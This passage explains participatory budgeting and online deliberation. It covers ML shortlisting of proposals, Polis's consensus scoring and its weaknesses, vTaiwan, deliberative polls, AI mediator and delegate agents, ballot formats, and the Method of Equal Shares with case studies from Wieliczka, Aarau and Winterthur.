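Reading 1,300 proposals takes a lot of staff time, and Zambrano and colleagues tested whether software could sort them first. They trained statistical models on one year's budget vote and used them to predict the next vote in the same city. In Toulouse, France, the models learned from 200 projects in the 2022 vote and predicted results for 183 projects in 2024. In Wrocław, Poland, they learned from 52 projects in 2016 and predicted results for 50 in 2017. The models used each project's title, description, category, district and cost, but no data about individual voters.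 The researchers also asked two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, to estimate each project's votes. The most successful version of this approach first gave the language model similar projects from the earlier vote, along with their results.

The researchers measured accuracy partly by Kendall's τ, which compares the predicted ranking with the real one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a ranking no better than chance. Ignoring ties, the share of project pairs that a model puts in the right order is

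(1 + τ) / 2

The best τ was 0.36 in Toulouse and 0.51 in Wrocław, so the best models ordered about 68% and 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

For a shortlist, placing the eventual winners near the top matters more than getting the overall ranking right. The researchers compared each model's predicted winners with the actual winners, and calculated a score by dividing the number of projects on both lists by the number on at least one. In Toulouse the best score was 0.43, against 0.28 for random guessing. If the two lists were equally long, the model correctly predicted about 43 of the 72 winners, and guessing would have found about 32. In Wrocław the best score was 0.33, or about 4 of 8 winners. The model with the best overall ranking in Wrocław scored only 0.10, or one or two winners.

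These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they are the best of 14 variants and a city wouldn't know beforehand which variant to pick. Newer language models might do better. A more basic problem is that the test included only projects that had already passed the cities' own selection, while the tool is meant for projects that haven't yet been through it.

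The researchers compared the top 30% of the predicted ranking with the real top 30% in Toulouse, about 55 projects each. The overlap score reached at most 0.35, so using the predictions as a cut-off would have excluded roughly half of the most popular projects. The researchers recommend using the predictions only as a first ranking for people to review.

Even a more accurate model will favor proposals that resemble past winners if it learns from past votes. Zambrano and colleagues call this a status-quo bias and give the example of a project the city has already funded, which would score high even though the city doesn't need to build it twice. Proposers could also learn to imitate the wording of earlier winners. The bias could reinforce itself if the software keeps an unfamiliar kind of project off the ballot. That project would get no votes, so next year's training data would contain no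 evidence that anyone would have wanted it.

Popularity is also only one possible aim for a shortlist. *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting* (Rey, Endriss and de Haan, 2020) develops rules with other aims. The survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) summarizes these aims as representing a variety of voters, including a variety of proposals, and keeping the list short enough to read. Suppose the park attracts ten proposals, six of them from a dog owners' club, and the ballot has room for four. If dog facilities did well last year, a ranking by predicted votes may fill all four places with the club's proposals. A rule designed for variety among proposals would admit one dog run and three proposals of other kinds. A rule designed for variety among the people represented might give the club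 one place even if its six ideas had nothing in common. None of these rules is neutral, so a city has to choose an aim before it can automate shortlisting.

### Is the control justified?

Organizers defend agenda control by arguing that some proposals are impossible, some are illegal, and voters can't cope with too many. The first two arguments are strong. Madrid's residents used the site to propose a new airport in another municipality, which the city had no power to build. The single ticket is a stronger example, because tens of thousands of people supported it and a large majority voted for it before anyone had settled who could grant it. An early legal check would have spared them the effort, or at least made clear that they were voting on a request to the consortium.

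Screening can give proposers advice instead of just rejecting their proposals. On Mudamos, a Brazilian site for citizens' bills, volunteer lawyers tell proposers whether a draft meets the constitutional requirements for a citizens' initiative. Madrid's officials were not allowed to give feedback on proposals, so residents often wrote ones that duplicated existing law or fell outside the city's powers. In that respect, Madrid screened too little at the start, when advice could still have improved a proposal.

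The argument that long ballots overload voters is weaker. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, examined data from more than 150 budget votes on a platform run by Stanford University. Voters spent more time on complex ballots, such as those with more projects, but were no more likely to abandon them. However, voters may finish a ballot without reading all of it. Toulouse has put 183 projects to a vote at once, and a voter there may simply pick three from the first page. Voters in Rio Grande do Sul favored projects near the top of the ballot even though it listed at most 20.

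Ballot position seems to matter less when voters know the options. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) studied the 2022 mayoral election in Oakland, California, where voters ranked ten candidates, and found that most of the 190 estimated effects of ballot position were statistically insignificant. One of the few exceptions involved one of the three competitive candidates, for whom a small effect could change the result. Mayoral candidates campaign for months, while most budget projects are new to the people voting on them. An organizer with a long list can shuffle it for each voter so that no project benefits from its position, although this doesn't make anyone read further. Shuffling is milder than removing options, and the evidence on abandonment suggests that cities could often try it first.

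### The agenda in AI projects

In AI projects, whoever picks the prompts, sample answers and seed statements sets the agenda. OpenAI selected the prompts for its public input work, for example, and Anthropic wrote the seed statements for its 2023 experiment. The mechanism is the same as in cities, since people can express a preference only about what they see, but the evidence from cities doesn't show how large the effect is for a language model.

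Suppose the company in the chatbot vote shows its panel pairs of answers to the tax policy question, and every answer lays out both sides' arguments, with differences only in length and tone. The panel's choices will train the reward model on length and tone. They won't show whether the panel wants the chatbot to give an opinion, even if most members do. The company could still truthfully report that citizens had judged its answers on a political question. Seed statements are less restrictive, because participants can add their own. But early statements may collect votes before others exist, much as the first proposals did in Madrid, and they suggest to later participants what the conversation is about.

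Someone has to select the prompts people vote on, because there is no complete list of what people might ask a chatbot, whereas a city could in principle put every legal proposal on a very long ballot. Mistakes in selecting prompts are also harder to notice than in a city vote. When Madrid's officials rejected a project, its author knew and could complain, but nobody is in that position when a prompt is left out because no one thought of it.

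## Online deliberation: finding agreement and changing minds

Polis lets participants fill some of the gaps in an organizer's agenda. If the company in the imaginary chatbot vote forgot to ask about sources, a participant could write "The chatbot should cite its sources" for others to vote on. But the organizer can still reject the statement, and the software determines how many people see it and whether it counts as common ground.

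### How Polis finds agreement

Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic. The program's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it processes the votes:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0.
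2. It drops participants with fewer than seven votes and fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
3. It reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis. This method finds the two patterns of voting that account for most of the differences between participants, and places each participant on a flat map according to how closely they follow each pattern.
4. It sorts the participants into between two and five groups of neighbors on the map, using an algorithm called k-means. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, regards k-means as very limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret.
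5. It scores each statement by agreement across the groups.

For the score, Polis first estimates the chance that a member of group g agrees with statement s:

P(g, s) = (agree votes in g + 1) / (all votes in g + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. The score is the product of the estimates for all the groups:

score(s) = P(1, s) × P(2, s) × …

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements in the chatbot vote, and Polis has sorted them into a group of 80 and a group of 20.

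| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should give its own opinion on tax policy | 76 | 2 | 78% | 0.94 × 0.14 = 0.13 |
| The chatbot should give figures for both tax plans | 48 | 14 | 62% | 0.60 × 0.68 = 0.41 |

A majority vote would put the first statement ahead, but Polis ranks the second higher because both groups mostly support it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this is deliberate. Even one small group can keep a statement from scoring high by uniting against it, which protects minorities from being outvoted on everything.

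The score ignores the size of the groups, which can produce odd results. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements that 60 people support. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, a statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other statement scores 0.43, because 30 people in each group support it, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one. A statement that most of the larger group doesn't support therefore scores higher on Polis than one that a majority of both groups supports.

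A simple alternative is to score each statement by its lowest level of support in any group, which gives 0.6 and 0.43 and reverses the order. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used this rule, among others, to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could accept. The researchers defined the groups in advance by demographics, so the scores didn't depend on an algorithm's map.

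### Where the method breaks down

Most cells in Polis's table of participants' votes on statements are empty. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyzed 119 conversations and found that the median open-ended one had 208 statements, while the median participant voted on 27 of them in a first session. Filling the empty cells with averages can make people look more typical than they are. Polis partly corrects for this by moving people with few votes away from the center of the map, but its developers call the correction somewhat ad hoc. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis isn't designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that k-means can put people into a group whose center is far from their own views.

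Blair and colleagues tested how missing votes affect the Polis score. They took complete records of which candidates voters approved of in two French presidential elections, with more than 2,500 voters in each, then hid some of the votes and checked whether the score still ranked the candidates in the same order. The ranking got noticeably worse once more than half the votes were missing. When the researchers hid votes in the pattern that Polis's own method of choosing statements would produce, the ranking was worse than chance at low voting rates. In a public collection of Polis datasets, the median conversation has only 15.5% of its possible votes.

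This test is probably harsher than real use because the elections had only 12 and 16 candidates. A voter who rates 15% of 16 candidates rates two or three, fewer than Polis's seven-vote minimum, whereas a typical Polis participant votes on dozens of statements. But the score also did badly with no votes missing. In the 2007 data, 47% of the voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, and his support was spread widely. The score still ranked him 11th of 12 because the algorithm happened to group voters in a way that made him look divisive.

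The groups are rather fragile in real conversations too. Polis updates them as votes come in, starting each time from the previous map, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right. A report that "the public divides into two camps" may partly result from the software, which always produces at least two groups.

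Statements that participants enter late have a further disadvantage, since people who have already left won't vote on them unless they return, and only about 8.5% of participants came back for a second session. To compensate, Polis shows new statements more often, but it also favors statements that people have agreed with so far. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that everyone opposed, if they are otherwise alike. Gelauff also found that a bug had switched off these priorities from March 2025 to July 2026, so conversations in that period showed statements in a roughly random order.

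A late statement can also score too high. If only three people in each of two groups have voted on it, and all of them agreed, its score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, above the 0.41 in the chatbot example, where 100 people voted.

Organizers can avoid most missing votes by keeping the list of statements short. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations with short lists, compared with 15% in open-ended ones. But a short list gives participants less influence over the agenda, and they already have less than the format suggests. In the conversations Gelauff could classify, organizers rejected about 45% of participants' submissions. Polis doesn't show participants what happened to their submissions.

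The winning statements may also be bland. On Polis, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) warns that the most widely approved points may be less relevant and argues for giving more weight to issues that matter to the discussion. Polis has no measure of importance, although its developers have considered letting participants mark a statement as important to them.

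Vagueness doesn't seem to be a reliable way for a statement to win support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that highly ambiguous Polis statements did not win support across groups, perhaps because neither side could tell what they would mean in practice. In a separate analysis of statements written for groups with mixed opinions, highly ambiguous ones failed to win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic. But a clear statement can still settle nothing. "The chatbot should get its facts right" would do well in every group but wouldn't help the company decide about tax policy.

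Finally, the protection for minorities covers only people who take part, since a group with no participants can't block anything. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection had 33,547 participants, but they were early supporters of Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, deciding in 2018 what it should stand for. A company can avoid this problem by inviting a representative sample, as Anthropic did when it used Polis in 2023.

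### vTaiwan's record

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process that followed Taiwan's Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied the parliament over a bill on trade with mainland China. Volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, built vTaiwan with the government's support. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, an article by a vTaiwan contributor, describes four stages. The community first chooses an issue and identifies the people affected, then collects opinions online, then brings stakeholders together to discuss the most disputed points, and finally turns the result into draft regulations or a report.

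The first big test, in August 2015, concerned Uber, whose arrival had set off a conflict with taxi drivers. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderation and the seven-vote minimum reduced this to 1,238 participants and 98 statements. *The Join platform & vTaiwan*, a 2022 assessment by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, instead reports more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements. Small and colleagues, as the developers, worked from the voting data, so their figures are probably more accurate.

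Polis sorted participants into one group in favor of Uber and one against. Both groups supported liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation, and nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services. Some of this agreement disappeared when statements were more specific. Both groups wanted fair regulation, for instance, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. The insurance requirement was more useful because a legislator could write it into a bill. After a two-hour public meeting with the stakeholders, the proposals became a draft bill, and Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that many of them passed.

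We can't credit this to Polis alone. Government agencies had asked vTaiwan to take on the case, so they were already looking for a way to regulate Uber, and nobody knows what they would have done without the vote.

vTaiwan is widely said to have handled 26 issues, of which 80%, or about 21, led to some government action. This fits the vTaiwan contributor's figure of "over 20 legislative reviews". Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, write instead that vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of legislation, which may wrongly count every issue as a law. Neither figure comes from a disinterested source, since one is from a contributor and Yang and Bachmann had helped vTaiwan design a later event. "Government action" can also include a reply or a report, which is much easier to get than a law.

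The sources disagree about who runs vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* says that a government unit runs the process and that staff from the relevant agencies must take part. Bertelsmann Stiftung, which has less of a stake, says that g0v runs it and that the government can refuse to discuss an issue there. It also found that vTaiwan's several stages and heavy use of technology favored educated, tech-savvy people, and that the process had therefore come to deal mainly with digital policy.

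vTaiwan declined after 2019. The contributor gives three reasons: members left, the government turned to other ways of consulting the public, and the pandemic interrupted activities. One of the alternatives was the government's own petition site, Join, where any proposal with 5,000 supporters gets a reasoned reply from the responsible agencies. By June 2022, 289 of its 13,853 proposals had reached that number.

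Volunteers relaunched vTaiwan in 2023 and began working on AI, with one of ten grants from OpenAI. Participants in their consultation agreed, among other things, that AI systems should have "higher cultural sensitivity", which leaves developers to work out what that means. Participants valued the chance to influence developers but doubted whether developers would take their input seriously.

In December 2024, vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center held a roundtable on how Taiwan should regulate AI. Yang and Bachmann report that 104 people voted on Polis beforehand and 44 self-selected participants attended a workshop in Taipei. The two groups overlapped only partly, and the organizers collected no demographic data. These numbers are small for a national question but not unusual for Polis. The median conversation in Gelauff's analysis had 332 participants, and the ten conversations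 that the Dutch platform PolisNL published between 2021 and 2025 each had 118 to 1,213.

At the workshop, people voted on the five statements that had most divided the online participants, discussed them, and voted again. Votes ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average vote on the statement that governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69. The average for requiring AI companies to disclose their algorithms and data fell from −0.03 to −0.34, and 53% of voters changed their answer. Only 30% changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

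Participants' opinions on the disclosure statement converged as they shifted toward disagreeing with it, so discussion can bring people closer together without making them favor a proposal more. The workshop can't show that better arguments caused the shifts, because participants could see the room's votes in real time. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that this may have pushed some toward the prevailing opinion.

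### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, which make the same before-and-after comparison with a random sample instead of volunteers. A Polis conversation shows where people agree today, while a deliberative poll can show which opinions people still hold after reading briefing material and arguing with someone who disagrees.

The organizer also needs a control group, which answers both surveys without taking part in the discussion, to estimate how much of a change the discussion caused. Suppose support for laying out both sides' arguments rises from 50% to 62% among participants in the chatbot vote and from 50% to 55% in the control group. The best estimate of the discussion's effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points. The other 5 points may come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

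Meta held a Community Forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. That is large for a deliberation but less so for comparing countries. An equal split would put about 386 participants in each country, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Small-group discussion also takes a lot of labor. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021), a review of 85 publications on online deliberation, cites an estimate that text-based discussions need one human moderator for every 20 users. By that ratio, a forum of 1,545 people would need about 77. Human moderators can also bring their own biases. Stanford's online deliberation platform moderates small video calls automatically. This makes larger forums practical but gives the software's designers influence over who speaks and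 for how long.

The make-up of a group can also affect participants' experience. In Yang and Bachmann's study of a Swiss city's culture budget, 76% of participants said that decisions in like-minded groups reflected their preferences, compared with 55% for mixed groups. Like-minded people reach agreement more easily, so an organizer who wants to test opinions has to accept some discomfort.

The more basic dispute is about whose opinions the result represents. Fishkin argues that people who haven't deliberated are likely to be disengaged and inattentive, which is a reason to prefer the informed answer. But Shortall and colleagues cite evidence that the wider public responds to the same information quite differently from people who have deliberated. If a company trained its chatbot on participants' opinions at the end of a forum, the chatbot might follow views that many users don't hold and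 wouldn't adopt after reading a summary. Publishing participants' opinions from before and after the forum would at least let outsiders see how much they changed.

### AI mediators and AI delegates

Language models can take over some of a moderator's work. In the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, participants write down their opinions and a model drafts statements that the group might accept. Participants rank the drafts, a voting rule picks the winner, and participants can then criticize it so that the model can revise it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated the Habermas Machine's statements above those of human mediators. But people still have to read, write and come back for the next round, which limits how many will take part.

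Habermolt, a website built by Low and colleagues, removes this limit by sending an AI agent in each person's place. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It regularly checks the open deliberations and joins the ones it judges it has enough information about. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed consensus statements, and may propose one of its own. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs across all the rankings. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

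The agents' opinions tended to sound alike. The researchers compared texts within the same deliberation, using a similarity measure on which 1 means the closest match. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).

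The most likely explanation is that the models give their own usual answer when they lack information about a user. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views to begin with. If the explanation is right, adding more agents won't help, because fifty agents that share a model's tendencies provide much less information about the public than fifty people do.

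The site also produced bland winning statements. The researchers compared them with statements from nine other methods, using two language models as judges. On a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), the winners averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Statements that a single model wrote when told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9.

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both very specific and very representative, but their two judges disagreed about how much less representative the specific statements were. Each judge compared the statements with a standard draft from the point of view of each agent's user, though the users themselves weren't asked. In one judge's clear verdicts, the winning statements beat the draft 62% of the time and the specific statements 26%. In the other's, the figures were 93% and 87%.

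Users rarely checked what their agents did. Of the 91 people whose agent on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but those who never looked couldn't have caught a mistake. Correcting the agent's notes changes only future deliberations. The old opinions stay in place until the user finds and edits each one, which takes more work the more active the agent has been.

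When an agent deliberates for a person, the person also misses the chance to learn and reconsider. Low and colleagues note that reading the winning statement might still change a user's mind, but when someone edits an opinion, the site can't distinguish a change of mind from a correction to the agent.

This makes it hard to define a faithful agent. Jarrett and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent represents someone well if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. But a person who is present hears the other side and may change their mind. More than half of the voters at the Taipei workshop changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, so agents that repeated their users' original answers would have got those votes wrong.

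## Ballot formats and counting rules

Even after an organizer has settled the list of options, the ballot format and the counting rule can change the result. Suppose the park's €200,000 has to cover a playground for €160,000, shade trees for €100,000 and a dog run for €100,000. Of 100 voters, 45 want the playground most and the trees next, 30 want the trees and then the dog run, and 25 want the dog run and then the trees. If each voter marks one project, the playground wins with 45 votes, and neither of the others fits in the remaining €40,000. If each voter marks two, with the same preferences, the trees get 100 votes and the dog run 55, and together they use up the budget, so the playground isn't funded.

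### What voters mark on the ballot

| Ballot | What the voter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Marks the projects they support, usually up to a limit | Warsaw: up to 15 local and 10 citywide projects |
| Ranking | Puts a few projects in order | Kraków: 3 points for the first choice, 2 for the second, 1 for the third |
| Knapsack | Picks any number of projects whose total cost fits the budget | Some US cities on Stanford's platform |
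| Points | Divides a fixed number of points among projects | Częstochowa: 10 points |

The Polish examples come from *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a public library of data from more than 650 budget votes. Approval ballots are easy to explain, but they don't show how voters weigh cost. Someone who marks a €100,000 playground might have preferred to repair two existing playgrounds for €50,000 each. With a knapsack ballot, voters have to make that choice, much as officials do. A points ballot lets them show how strongly they support each project.

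Limiting voters to very few choices may also affect what people propose. In Wrocław, each resident can vote for only one local and one citywide project, and small, cheap projects are rarer there than in Warsaw. Faliszewski and colleagues suspect that the ballot format discourages people from proposing them, which makes sense, since few people would use their only local vote on a bench.

Using platform data, Gelauff and Goel found that longer ballots don't make people give up. They also found that voters spent more time on knapsack ballots than on approval ballots and were about 4 percentage points more likely to abandon them. But cities chose their own formats, and those that chose the knapsack may have recruited voters differently. In a few elections, the platform offered voters a second, unofficial ballot in a randomly assigned format. On these second ballots, people spent longer on the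 knapsack format than on the ranking format but abandoned it less often. It's therefore unclear whether the knapsack format makes voters more likely to abandon a ballot.

The ballot format has a clearer effect on the cost of the projects voters choose. In 17 elections, some voters filled in both an approval and a knapsack ballot. The average cost of the projects they chose was significantly higher on the approval ballot in 13 of these elections and significantly lower in two. The mean difference was about 4% of the election's budget. The most expensive project on each person's ballot cost about the same in both formats, so people with a knapsack ballot seem to keep their expensive favorite and spend the rest of the budget on cheap projects. Voters filled in the approval ballot first in all but one election, so seeing the list a second time may explain part of the difference.

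Gelauff and Goel also recounted ranked ballots from 31 elections as if voters had used other formats, and compared the resulting budgets using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The budget from counting only first choices had a similarity of 0.76 to the one from counting each voter's top five equally, and 0.71 to the one from filling a knapsack from the same rankings. Different versions of the Borda count, which gives each place in the ranking a set number of points, mostly scored 0.9 or more against one another. Organizers should therefore worry more about how many projects people can choose than about the exact points for each rank.

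### The greedy rule and the Method of Equal Shares

According to *Comparison with other voting systems for participatory budgeting*, almost every city uses the greedy rule, which funds projects in order of votes. Cities differ in how they handle leftover money. If the budget is €100,000 and the three most popular projects cost €70,000, €50,000 and €30,000, a city could fund the first and then either fund part of the second, skip to the third, or save the remaining €30,000 for next year.

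The greedy rule is simple, but it gives voters' ballots full weight on every project, however many of their projects have already won. A slim majority that votes together can therefore decide how the whole budget is spent. The rule also ignores cost when ranking projects, so proposers have little reason to ask for less money.

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced the Method of Equal Shares in 2020, and developed it further with Grzegorz Pierczyński in 2021. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives the procedure for approval ballots:

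1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. This money exists only in the calculation.
2. Set aside any project whose supporters don't have enough money left between them to pay for it.
3. Split the cost of each remaining project as equally as possible among its supporters. Anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left, and the others make up the difference.
4. Calculate each project's effective vote count, which is its cost divided by the largest payment any supporter would make.
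5. Fund the project with the highest effective vote count and deduct the payments. Repeat from step 2 until supporters can't afford any more projects.

Suppose a project costs €50 and has five supporters, two of whom have only €5 left. Those two pay €5 each and the other three pay €13.33 each. The effective vote count is 50 / 13.33 = 3.75, so the two who have already spent most of their money count for less than half a vote each.

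With a points ballot, supporters pay in proportion to the value they place on the project. The method looks for the price ρ at which

cost of project p = sum over voters of min(bᵢ, ρ × uᵢ(p))

where bᵢ is the money voter i has left and uᵢ(p) is the project's value to that voter. Each round, the project with the lowest ρ wins.

Suppose 51 of 100 voters are dog owners who support ten dog projects for the park, and the other 49 are parents who support ten children's projects. Every project costs €20,000, and the budget is €200,000. Each dog project gets 51 votes and each children's project gets 49, so the dog projects get the whole budget under the greedy rule.

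Under the Method of Equal Shares, each voter starts with €2,000. The 51 supporters of a dog project split its €20,000 cost, paying about €392 each, so the dog owners can afford five. The parents have €98,000 between them, which pays for four children's projects and leaves €18,000, €2,000 short of the cost of another. The basic method stops there, with €20,000 of the real budget unspent.

Organizers usually fix this with a completion step. They raise every voter's share slightly and recount, repeating this for as long as the total cost of the winning projects stays within the real budget. Once the share reaches €2,041, the parents can afford their fifth project.

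| | Greedy rule | Equal Shares, basic | Equal Shares, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog projects | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Children's projects | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Money spent | €200,000 | €180,000 | €200,000 |

Electowiki's *Method of Equal Shares* gives a similar example and reports five projects for each side, which is right only with the completion step.

Completion matters in practice because the basic Method of Equal Shares would leave much of a city's budget unspent. Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024), in *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, calculated that it would spend only 45% of the budget on average in real elections. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* puts the figure at about 70%.

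The method gives small groups a guarantee. If 10% of voters vote only for the same project, and it costs no more than 10% of the budget, it will be funded, because nobody else can spend those voters' share of the money. The greedy rule has no comparable guarantee. Under that rule, a project that costs 1% of the budget may need votes from more than 30% of voters to win, according to the method's website (*mathematical guarantees*).

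### Wieliczka, Aarau and Winterthur

The Polish municipality of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in an April 2023 vote on environmental projects. The 6,586 voters could approve as many of the 64 projects as they liked. Thirty projects won, using almost all of the budget of 1 million złoty (about €220,000). *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) compares this result with a recount of the same ballots under the greedy rule. Under Equal Shares, 18% of voters got nothing they had voted for, compared with 28% under the greedy rule. The greedy rule would also have funded only 23 projects, with none in the south of the municipality.

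About half of the voters marked only one project, and no rule could have satisfied all of them. Among voters who marked at least two, 9% had none of their choices funded under Equal Shares, compared with 15% under the greedy rule.

Completion raised every voter's share equally, from about 151 złoty to 313, but voters did not have equal influence on the actual spending. The larger shares totaled roughly twice the real budget, so voters left more than half of this imaginary money unspent, mostly because their remaining projects had too little support.

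Under this method, a losing proposer can learn exactly why their project lost, though the explanation may not be very satisfying. One 50,000-złoty project lost because its supporters had 49,998 złoty left. A 100,000-złoty project lost partly because 43% of its supporters had also voted for a more popular project and had already spent 40,000 złoty on it. Some of them might have left the popular project off their ballots if they had known this, a complication that voters mostly avoid under the greedy rule.

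Aarau, Switzerland, used the method two months later with a points ballot. Voters divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. Seventeen projects won a share of CHF 50,000, whereas the greedy rule would have funded seven. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that the winners came from every district, and that the greedy rule would have chosen only citywide projects and projects in the center.

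The most prominent losing project was a "wild bees' paradise". It was the third most popular project, with support from 34% of voters, but it would have taken 40% of the budget. Its supporters started with about 34% of the money, so they couldn't have paid for it even with all of their original shares. By the end of 2024, the city had carried out nine of the 17 winning projects and extended the deadline for five. The other three had proved unworkable.

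Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, surveyed residents before and after the vote. Among people they could match across the surveys, the share who preferred Equal Shares to the greedy rule rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who considered it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. Even supporters of the bee project tended to prefer Equal Shares. Explaining the method added only about 5 percentage points to the shift, so people seem to have judged it mainly by its results.

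These figures probably overstate its popularity. The first survey asked about a simple invented election and the second about Aarau's real results, so they don't measure a change in answers to the same question. Only 808 people answered the second survey, compared with 3,592 for the first, and they had volunteered their email addresses. Answers to more specific questions were less favorable. About 53% said they understood how the method calculates the winners, and only 41% thought it fair that popular but expensive projects have trouble winning. This is compatible with the 89%, since people can dislike a consequence of a rule and still prefer it to the alternative.

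In Winterthur, also in Switzerland, a foundation asks a committee of residents to distribute about CHF 400,000 a year to cultural projects. In 2024, Yang and Bachmann helped the committee decide how much of the money an algorithm should allocate. Members first voted online, approving projects from a shortlist of 56. Then 35 of them met and moved a slider to see which projects the Method of Equal Shares would fund with different amounts of money. They let the method allocate CHF 190,000, half of the available money, and it selected 18 projects. Members could veto any of these but vetoed none, although they halved the grant for an online events calendar. They chose another 17 projects through group discussion. Only seven of those would have won if the votes had decided the second half too.

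In a survey afterwards, 62% called the method very fair and 23% somewhat fair, and 81% wanted to keep the even split. But the organizers had proposed that split as the default, which Yang and Bachmann acknowledge may have steered the decision. The committee clearly accepted sharing control with an algorithm, but we can't tell whether it would have chosen an even split without the default.

The next committee combined votes and discussion in a single count. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents agreed on eight aims for the funding, such as inclusion, and then worked in groups to assess proposals against those aims. The algorithm gave imaginary money to both the voters and the aims, and a proposal won if the two sources together could pay for it. Each of the 43 winners came with a receipt showing how much came from each source.

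### Who did the research, and what the method gives up

Much of the favorable evidence comes from people who designed or promoted the method. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron were on the team that analyzed Wieliczka's results and are also colleagues of Faliszewski. The researchers in Aarau and Winterthur helped design the processes they evaluated. Their involvement is a reason to check the choice of measures, though it doesn't make the recounts wrong, and anyone with the ballots can repeat them.

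Faliszewski and colleagues recounted votes from seven Polish cities. In Warsaw, with all projects on one citywide ballot, the share of voters who had none of their supported projects funded fell from 16% under the greedy rule to 6% under Equal Shares. Equal Shares also funded 43% more of the projects that the average voter supported, but spent 13% less money in total on those projects. It therefore does better than the greedy rule when results are measured by the number of projects, which favors funding many cheap ones, but worse when they are measured by the money spent.

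Much of the method's advantage also depends on what a city compares it with. Faliszewski and colleagues found only small differences between the two rules when both ranked projects by votes per złoty instead of total votes. A city that mainly wants to stop expensive projects from crowding out cheap ones could therefore keep the greedy rule and divide each project's votes by its cost. But that wouldn't guarantee anything to a minority facing a united majority. In the park example, every project costs the same, so the dog owners would still win all ten.

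Equal Shares seems less sensitive to the ballot format than the greedy rule. Researchers converted points ballots into approval ballots by treating any points as approval. With citywide counting in Gdańsk, 87% of the original spending under Equal Shares went to projects that also won after the conversion, compared with 39% under the greedy rule. The conversion tests only the counting, because voters might have marked different projects on a real approval ballot.

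Skowron co-wrote one of the sharpest criticisms of Equal Shares. In 2020, residents of the Helenka district of Zabrze, Poland, voted on two projects. New sports facilities had 403 supporters and would have cost the entire budget of 310,000. A plant sculpture had 11 supporters and cost 6,000. Equal Shares would have funded the sculpture, because its supporters' shares of the budget came to about 8,200. The remaining money could not have paid for the sports facilities, so more than 97% of voters would have got nothing. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues point out that any rule satisfying extended justified representation, a standard definition of proportionality, has to fund the sculpture.

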